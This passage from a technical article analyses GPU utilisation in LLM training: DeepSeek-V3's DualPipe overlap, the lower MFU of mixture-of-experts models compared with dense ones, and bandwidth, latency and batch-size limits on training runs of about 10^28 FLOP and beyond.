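The 1:1 figure is plausible with these measures. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that training takes 250 billion FLOPs per token. The forward pass accounts for about 1.4 billion of these per layer, which takes 1.4 microseconds at the 16-bit peak. Sending the token out and back four times moves 86 kilobytes, which takes 1.7 microseconds at the network's full speed of 50 gigabytes per second. Both the chips and the network would run slightly below these speeds.

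DeepSeek then arranged for the two to happen at once, with a pipeline schedule called DualPipe:

1. Each GPU works on two small batches together, one in its forward pass and one in its backward pass.
2. The software divides each layer into attention, sending tokens out, expert computation and returning the results.
3. While one batch's tokens are travelling, the GPU computes on the other batch.
4. The backward pass computes the gradients of the inputs separately from those of the weights. Other chips are waiting for the input gradients, while the weight gradients can fill gaps later.

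Batches enter the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the idle time at the start and finish of a step but requires each GPU to store two copies of its share of the weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this schedule can completely overlap the all-to-all communication with computation.

Even when communication overlaps with computation, it occupies multiprocessors that could otherwise do arithmetic. Up to 20 of the GPU's 132 multiprocessors handled communication. In NVIDIA's tests with DeepSeek's communication software, setting aside 20 multiprocessors lowered the efficiency of matrix multiplication by roughly 20%.

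DeepSeek expects the method to keep working for larger models as long as the ratio of computation to communication stays constant. This is reasonable by the formula above if the experts don't get narrower and tokens don't visit more servers. But a constant ratio only lets a larger model run as well as a smaller one, while the square-cube law lets larger dense pipelines run better than smaller ones.

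### Measured utilisation of sparse models

For a mixture-of-experts model, MFU counts only the arithmetic of the experts that each token uses. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 trained at 385 teraFLOPS per GPU on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak for this work but slower NVLink. They give an MFU of 38.9%, or 43.7% if attention is counted without its causal mask. The lower figure is within the 38–43% range of the largest Llama 3.1 model, so the sparse model looks as efficient as the dense one.

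That comparison makes DeepSeek's training look more efficient than it was, because Zhao and colleagues divide by the 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8 bits. Against the 8-bit peak, the MFU is about 19%. Some of the loss comes from pipeline idle time, which took 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step. The optimiser took 0.3 seconds.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports training speeds for two sparse models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, in 8-bit arithmetic. The table converts these speeds to shares of the 8-bit peak and adds NVIDIA's November 2025 results for dense Llama models.

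| System | DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | Qwen3-235B (sparse) | Llama 3 70B (dense) | Llama 3.1 405B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 19% | not given | 36% | 37% |
| GB200 | 21% | 18% | 39% | 41% |
| GB300 | 25% | 19% | 41% | 50% |

On the same kind of chip, the sparse models reach roughly half the utilisation of the dense ones. Software versions and batch sizes differ between the two sets of tests, but probably not by enough to explain a factor of two. The gap may be even larger in real training runs, because NVIDIA forced the router to give every expert the same number of tokens. In a real run, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold them keep the other chips waiting. DeepSeek counteracted this by adjusting the router after each step to make overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen.

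The gap is narrower in 16-bit arithmetic. On H100s, Qwen3-235B reached 32%, compared with 42–50% for NVIDIA's dense models. DeepSeek-V3 reached 34% on GB200s.

Comparing rack-scale systems with H100s helps show how much of this loss comes from the links, because a 64-chip group fits inside one GB200 rack and doesn't use the network. With NVIDIA's communication software, sending out one batch of tokens took 4.6 milliseconds across 64 H100s and 0.7 milliseconds across 64 GB200 chips. Going from 8 chips to 64 made this step take seven times as long on H100s and less than twice as long on the GB200 rack.

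Yet DeepSeek-V3's utilisation rose only from 19% on the H100s to 21% on the GB200. On the H100s, NVIDIA's engineers had already overlapped most of the traffic with computation, using a schedule similar to DualPipe. This cut the time spent waiting for traffic from 30–40% of a step to under 5%. On the GB200 the arithmetic ran faster, and the main bottleneck became the CPU, which sends the GPU its instructions. Recording long sequences of operations, so that the GPU could replay them without new instructions, sped up training by 10%. The rack still processed 2.8 times as many tokens per second per GPU as the H100s, mostly because each of its GPUs has a higher peak FLOPS.

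NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications took about 70% of the running time in the largest Llama model but under 50% in DeepSeek-V3. Choosing experts and rearranging tokens added about 9% to a layer's running time, even after optimisation.

The NVIDIA report also cites small expert multiplications, with about 128 tokens per expert, as a cause of low utilization. That figure counts only the tokens from one chip, before pooling across chips. In the report's GB200 test, 64 chips each contributed a sequence of 4,096 tokens, so each expert should have received 8,192 tokens. On the H100s, pairs of chips shared a sequence, so each expert should have received 4,096. Both numbers are far above what the ridge point requires, so HBM bandwidth can't have limited the expert multiplications in these tests. The many separate operations and the work between them are a better explanation.

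On GB300s, Qwen3-235B ran at 974 teraFLOPS per chip with 4,096 tokens per sequence and at 1,150 with 131,072, though the second test used half as many chips. Longer sequences should raise the FLOPS rate if the experts are what lower it, because attention then makes up more of the arithmetic.

Software also makes a large difference. Jin and colleagues trained a model with 352 billion weights on 1,440 H100-generation GPUs at 1.41 million tokens per second, 1.88 times their rate with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. This speedup is nearly as large as the gap between sparse and dense models in the table. Guo and colleagues trained a small sparse model on 64 H100s almost as fast as an older program did on 96, with the same routing.

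### Lower utilisation, cheaper training

Sparse models can be a good use of chips even when their MFU is lower. The GPU time needed to train a model is the arithmetic it requires divided by the rate at which the chips perform it, and MFU measures only the rate. A model that runs at half the MFU still needs less GPU time if it reaches the same quality with less than half the FLOPs.

Zhao and colleagues compare the arithmetic per token of DeepSeek-V3 with that of two dense models. Their counts, combined with NVIDIA's measurements, show roughly how long each model would take on H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. The speeds of the dense models are estimates, and the estimate for the 72-billion-weight model assumes the same utilisation as Llama 3 70B.

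| Model | Training FLOPs per token | Share of peak | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 250 billion | 19% | 1,412 |
| Qwen, 72 billion weights, dense | 394 billion | 36% | about 1,800 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights, dense | 2,448 billion | 37% | about 300 |

DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of the largest Llama model. Its lower utilisation cancels half of that advantage, but it still processes nearly five times as many tokens per GPU. Ranking the two by MFU would therefore favour the model that needs more GPU time per token. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes DeepSeek-V3 as the strongest open base model of its time, particularly in code and mathematics.

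It is harder to say how much of the saving comes from sparsity, because DeepSeek trained later than Meta, on different data and with a different recipe. DeepSeek-V3 does 37% less arithmetic per token than the smaller, 72-billion-weight dense model but would take about 28% longer, so the only reason to choose it over the dense one is that it is a better model.

Expert width involves the same trade-off. Guo and colleagues cite scaling laws that predict better quality per FLOP from narrower experts and from using a smaller fraction of them. Both changes reduce the arithmetic per byte of HBM traffic, and narrower experts also reduce the arithmetic per byte sent between chips. Guo and colleagues therefore want designers to aim for quality per hour of computing instead of quality per FLOP. By that measure, the best expert width depends on the hardware, and a team with rack-scale NVLink can use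 narrower experts than one that has to send its tokens over a network.

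## Training runs of 10^28 FLOP and beyond

The largest measured run in the previous sections used 16,384 chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis of runs that need millions of chips is the strongest objection to the idea that high utilisation gets easier with scale. If a run has to finish in a fixed time, the number of chips must grow faster than the matrices do, so each chip gets a smaller multiplication even though larger models have larger matrices.

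### Why each chip's multiplication shrinks

According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight. At six FLOPs per weight per token, a model with N weights needs 6N × 20N = 120N² FLOPs. Doubling N quadruples both the compute and the number of chips needed to finish training in three months.

The work that chips can share at any moment grows more slowly. Layers have to run in order, and so do training steps, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Chips can only divide up the multiplications within a layer, and the size of these multiplications depends on the layer's weights and on the batch size b, the number of tokens per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse a simplified model of L blocks with two weight matrices each. They leave out attention and vector operations, which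 makes their limits somewhat optimistic.

For a fixed amount of arithmetic, a matrix multiplication moves the least data to and from HBM when its three dimensions are equal. The same is true of data sent between chips, so each chip's share of the multiplication should ideally have equal dimensions. A very large cluster should therefore split the batch and both dimensions of the weight matrix, rather than repeatedly splitting only one of them.

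Pipeline parallelism makes this harder. With one block per stage, keeping all L stages busy takes about 2L microbatches (parts of a batch that go through the pipeline separately), even if the schedule fills gaps by computing weight gradients. Each chip therefore multiplies only about 1/(2L) of its tokens at a time. With 100 blocks, this splits the cube into about 200 thin slabs.

For every microbatch, a chip does two multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which makes 12L in a row per training step. The run has 20N/b steps. If it lasts for a time t, each multiplication can take at most

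$$\frac{t}{(20N/b)\times 12L} = \frac{tb}{240\,NL}.$$

The arithmetic a given chip does in one matrix multiplication is therefore proportional to b/(NL). If a three-month run uses four million tokens per step (b) and the model has 100 blocks (L), each multiplication can take 1.3 milliseconds with a trillion weights (N) and 0.13 milliseconds with ten trillion. Faster chips do more arithmetic in that time, so the run needs fewer of them, but the time stays the same.

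### The smallest efficient piece of work

The minimum size of the pieces depends on the links. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server of eight H100s as one large chip, which holds a d′ × d′ piece of each weight matrix and multiplies it by b′ tokens at a time.

The network between servers sets the minimum d′. For one microbatch, the server does 12d′²b′ FLOPs and receives about 16d′b′ bytes of partial results, or 0.75d′ FLOPs per byte. To run near peak FLOPS, an H100 needs 19,800 FLOPs per byte on this link, so d′ has to be at least 26,400.

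HBM bandwidth sets the minimum b′. After each microbatch, the server adds the new weight gradients to a running total, which requires reading and writing every entry. This gives b′/2 FLOPs per byte, so b′ must be about 591 tokens, twice the usual rule of thumb, to reach the ridge point of 295 FLOPs per byte.

The number of servers that can work efficiently follows from these two sizes. Each weight matrix has N/2L weights and divides into N/(2Ld′²) pieces. There are L blocks on separate servers, and b/(2Lb′) copies of the model. Multiplying the three gives Nb/(4Ld′²b′) servers. If each runs at C FLOPS for a time t, their total output has to equal 120N², which gives the largest run at good utilisation:

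$$\text{compute} = \frac{1}{1920}\left(\frac{b}{L}\cdot\frac{Ct}{d'^2 b'}\right)^2.$$

For a server of eight H100s, C is 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, and three months is 7.9 million seconds. With b at four million and L at 100, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of this size would train a dense model with about 13 trillion weights on about 2.4 million H100s, and each multiplication would take about 0.1 milliseconds on a whole server. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a feed-forward multiplication for Falcon-180B took about 1 millisecond on a single A100, so that run was far from this limit.

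The formula is very sensitive to its inputs, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust it only to within an order of magnitude or two. Doubling the batch size quadruples the limit. Doubling the network bandwidth raises it 16-fold, because this halves d′ and the limit is inversely proportional to the fourth power of d′. Doubling the chip's peak FLOPS without improving its links lowers the limit 16-fold, which is why the formula gives the H100 a slightly lower limit (2 × 10²⁸ FLOP) than the A100 (3 × 10²⁸ FLOP).

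### Simulated limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a more detailed simulator that includes the caches inside each GPU and the different speeds of links within and between servers. For a run of a given size, it calculates the model's shape and batch size from assumed scaling rules, then searches for the smallest cluster that could finish the run within three months and the best way to divide the work across it. The simulator can use any mix of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, whereas Pati and colleagues' forecast relied on cutting every layer into hundreds of slices.

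The table gives the size of run at which MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| Chip | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The dense results are close to those from the formula. The simulator assumes that chips never fail and that no run needs to recompute activations, so real clusters would probably lose utilisation somewhat earlier.

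A run can continue past one of these limits. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips still makes training faster, but utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips.

### The latency limit

Latency is harder to overcome. An A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds for any multiplication, and messages between chips also take microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combine the two into a minimum of 9 microseconds per multiplication. Setting tb/(240NL) equal to 9 microseconds gives a model of about 146 trillion weights and a training run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, no amount of bandwidth can keep utilisation high beyond that size.

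A team that accepted poor utilisation could do a larger run by sending the whole batch through the model at once. Each step then needs only 4L multiplications in a row instead of 12L, so the model can be three times as large and the run can use nine times as much compute, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A larger run could not finish in three months with any number of chips, because the steps have to happen one after another and each takes a minimum amount of time.

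Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, predicts that latency will be the hardest constraint to overcome. Latency has improved more slowly since the V100 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Cutting it tenfold would raise the limit 100-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most that anything like current technology allows, because communication between chips would then take only several times as long as a single memory access.

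Both limits assume that each training step waits for the complete result of the previous one. DiLoCo relaxes this assumption by letting copies of the model train separately for many steps, which somewhat increases the loss.

### How fast the batch can grow

A larger batch would ease all of these constraints because it gives chips more tokens to share and reduces the number of steps, but the benefit shrinks as the batch grows. Each step uses b tokens to estimate how the weights should change, and more tokens make the estimate less noisy. At first, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Around the critical batch size, the estimate becomes accurate enough that adding more tokens to each step helps little.

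Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it with a curve that fits their training runs well:

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

Here D is the number of tokens needed to reach the target loss, and D_min is the smallest possible number. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as many tokens as the minimum and twice as many steps as training with an infinitely large batch. Training at a fifth of the critical batch size takes 20% more tokens than the minimum.

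MFU doesn't measure the extra computation an oversized batch requires. The simulator sets the batch to the critical size but still allows only 20 tokens per weight. If the batch were at the critical size as Bergsma and colleagues define it, the chips could be fully busy while half of their arithmetic made up for the oversized batch.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had little evidence on how the critical batch size changes with scale. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had reported that it depends only on the model's loss, not its size. A model with a lower loss is closer to the true distribution of text, so detecting its remaining errors takes more samples. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore argued that the critical batch size should be inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part that better training could remove. Under the Chinchilla law, reducible loss is roughly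 proportional to compute to the power −1/6, so they let the batch grow as compute to the power 1/6, starting from 4.2 million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, that gives 27 million tokens.

Later measurements suggest that the critical batch size grows faster. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that it grows as the number of weights to the power 0.47 when tokens and weights increase together. Bergsma and colleagues then separated the effects of tokens and weights by training hundreds of models on different amounts of data. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. Loss alone did not predict it, which undermines the argument for an exponent of 1/6. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that the growth comes mostly from training on more tokens.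 In compute-optimal training, tokens grow as the square root of compute, so the critical batch size should grow as compute to roughly the 1/4 power.

The difference is large for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would train a dense model on about 260 trillion tokens. The table extends four batch-size rules to that scale. The last two predict the batch size that gives the lowest loss, which is normally smaller than the critical batch size.

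| Rule for batch size | Tokens per step at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Compute to the power 1/6, the simulator's default | 27 million |
| Tokens to the power 0.47, as applied by Epoch AI | 105 million |
| Tokens to the power 0.52, fitted by Ant Group in 2026 | 190 million |
| Compute to the power 0.33, fitted by DeepSeek in 2024 | 530 million |

With the second rule, Epoch AI found that utilisation starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, and the closed formula gives about 10³⁰. With DeepSeek's exponent, the simulated limit rises to 3 × 10³³. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic, and later evidence supports them. Bergsma and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's rule gave sensible batch sizes for the models it covered, but that the best batch size depends on the number of tokens, not on compute. If so, the exponent of 0.33 is too high for models that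 keep to 20 tokens per weight.

All of these rules come from much smaller runs. The largest model in Bergsma and colleagues' tests had 3.3 billion weights. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rose quickly early in the training of the OLMo models and then levelled off, in much the same way at one and seven billion weights. A plateau would limit how far very long runs could enlarge their batches efficiently. The early rise means that a run can start with a small batch and enlarge it as the critical size grows. With this method, the one-billion-weight model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

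The critical batch size is also hard to determine. Researchers often look for a bend in a graph of steps against batch size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that if doubling the batch never quite halves the number of steps, returns are already diminishing before any bend. Definitions also differ. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* allows 20% more tokens than the minimum at the critical size, while Bergsma and colleagues allow 100%, so the two studies' exponents are easier to compare than their absolute numbers.

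### Batches in actual runs

Large training runs have already used bigger batches than the simulator's rule gives. For the largest Llama 3 model, at about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule gives 9 million tokens per step, but Meta used 16 million. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives about 27 million, including an allowance for sparsity, but DeepSeek used 63 million. Doubling the batch quadruples the limit on the size of efficient runs, if the larger batch doesn't require many extra tokens.

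New optimisers may raise the critical size further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought methods using more information about the shape of the loss might do this, but doubted they would be practical for frontier models. Khona, Vavre and colleagues tested two such methods, Muon and SOAP, at NVIDIA in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, scales the update to each weight separately. Muon and SOAP treat a weight matrix as a whole, so that a few strong directions in the gradient don't dominate the update.

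A mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them used per token, was trained on a trillion tokens. It reached a lower loss with the Muon optimizer at 50 million tokens per step than with AdamW at 25 million. The simulator's rule would have given about 9 million tokens per step for a run of that size. In tests on another model with 30 billion weights, Muon and SOAP remained stable at 100 million tokens per step.

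These tests don't measure the critical batch size or show that batches can grow without hurting model quality. In a third model, Muon with 75 million tokens per step did about as well overall as AdamW with 25 million. But Muon's score on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.2 to 55.6 when its batch grew from 25 million to 75 million tokens. The runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 400,000 times as much compute.

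The simulator's assumption about batch size now looks too generous for mixture-of-experts models. It lets the batch grow with the square root of the sparsity factor, the ratio of total experts to those each token uses. This is plausible because each expert gets only a small share of the tokens, but Khona and colleagues note that attention and the other shared parts still process the full batch, so its size has to work for them too.

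The third rule in the table comes from *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, in which Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group tested the effect of sparsity with 1,800 training runs. A model that used 1 in 64 experts did best with a batch about 1.4 times as large as a dense model's, while the simulator assumes a batch eight times as large. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the paper measured the best batch size and the simulator uses the critical one. In the closed formula, the largest efficient run is proportional to b² divided by the sparsity factor. If the critical batch size grows as little with sparsity as the best batch size does, sparsity lowers this limit, and the simulated advantage of sparse models on A100s and H100s would probably disappear.

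### Wider and shallower models

Depth matters as much as batch size in the formula, because the two appear only as the ratio b/L. Halving the number of blocks while keeping the total number of weights fixed doubles the size of each matrix and halves the number of sequential steps, which quadruples the limit. Adding weights to a model therefore helps a very large cluster, provided that they go into width instead of depth.

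The simulator makes models deeper as they grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took the rule from the models in the Chinchilla study, where the number of layers rose roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.27. Under their assumptions, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is nearly 600 blocks deep and about 52,000 wide. The added depth almost cancels the benefit of the larger batch, so b/L stays close to its value in the worked example. If depth stayed at 100 blocks while the batch grew at the default rate, the bandwidth limit would be near 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP according to the formula.

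No one knows how much quality such a shallow model would lose. The Chinchilla study didn't test whether its choice of depth was best, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little other research on the question. Epoch AI thinks designers are more likely to find ways to use larger batches than to hold depth constant.

With a fixed batch size, the limit is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per weight, because for the same compute, a smaller model trained on more tokens has smaller matrices to divide and takes more steps. The largest Llama 3 model used about 37 tokens per weight instead of 20, which would nearly halve the limit.

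Bergsma and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about small models trained for longer. Training on more tokens allows a larger batch, and if training time is proportional to total FLOPs divided by batch size, these models offer some of the best trade-offs between training time and total compute. That assumption about training time is reasonable for data parallelism. If a cluster could do all the arithmetic for a token at once, time would depend only on the number of steps, and large models trained on fewer tokens would finish sooner. Real clusters fall between these two cases because they can divide a matrix but must run the layers in order.

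### Faster links

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with several hypothetical improvements. "Low latency" means a tenth of the usual delay, both inside and between GPUs.

| Hardware | Limit, dense models | Limit, mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Low latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
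| NVLink between all GPUs, low latency | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, low latency | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, reducing latency alone raises the limit fivefold and using NVLink everywhere raises it 20-fold, but doing both raises it 2,500-fold. Latency becomes the bottleneck almost as soon as faster links remove the bandwidth constraint.

Part of the effect comes from on-chip memory. With much faster links between servers, each copy of the model can be spread over so many GPUs that its weights and gradients fit in their caches. The GPUs then don't have to fetch them from HBM for every microbatch, so microbatches of 16 tokens could be enough, instead of 591. For H100s connected by NVLink across servers, the bandwidth limit from the formula is 10³⁴ FLOP, far above the scale at which latency would reduce utilisation.

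Rack-scale systems have since moved partway towards this. Treating a 72-GPU GB200 rack as one large chip in the formula, with 50 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth per GPU as on the H100, gives a limit of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The larger group alone would raise the limit 81-fold, but the chips are also faster and need more FLOPs per byte sent over the same network, which offsets most of that gain. Also doubling the network bandwidth would raise the bandwidth limit to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, where latency becomes the bottleneck.

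### The largest run so far and the forecast

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year. It expected runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. At that growth rate, the 400-fold increase would take somewhat longer, about four years, which puts such runs in late 2028.

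If growth has continued at the same pace, the largest run by the end of 2026 would be around 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1/20 of the original limit. This is an extrapolation, because frontier labs rarely publish how much compute they use. The largest Llama 3 run, whose size and layout are public, used about 1/500 of the limit.

The forecast is therefore still untested, but 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP now looks too low an estimate of where utilisation will start to fall. Faster growth in batch size raises the limit to between 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP on the original H100 servers, and rack-scale links raise it about tenfold even with the original batch sizes. The smaller benefit from sparsity and the use of more than 20 tokens per weight lower the limit, but probably not by enough to cancel both gains.

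Cost may become the tighter constraint. At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per H100-hour, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $20 billion even if every chip ran at its stated peak. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.
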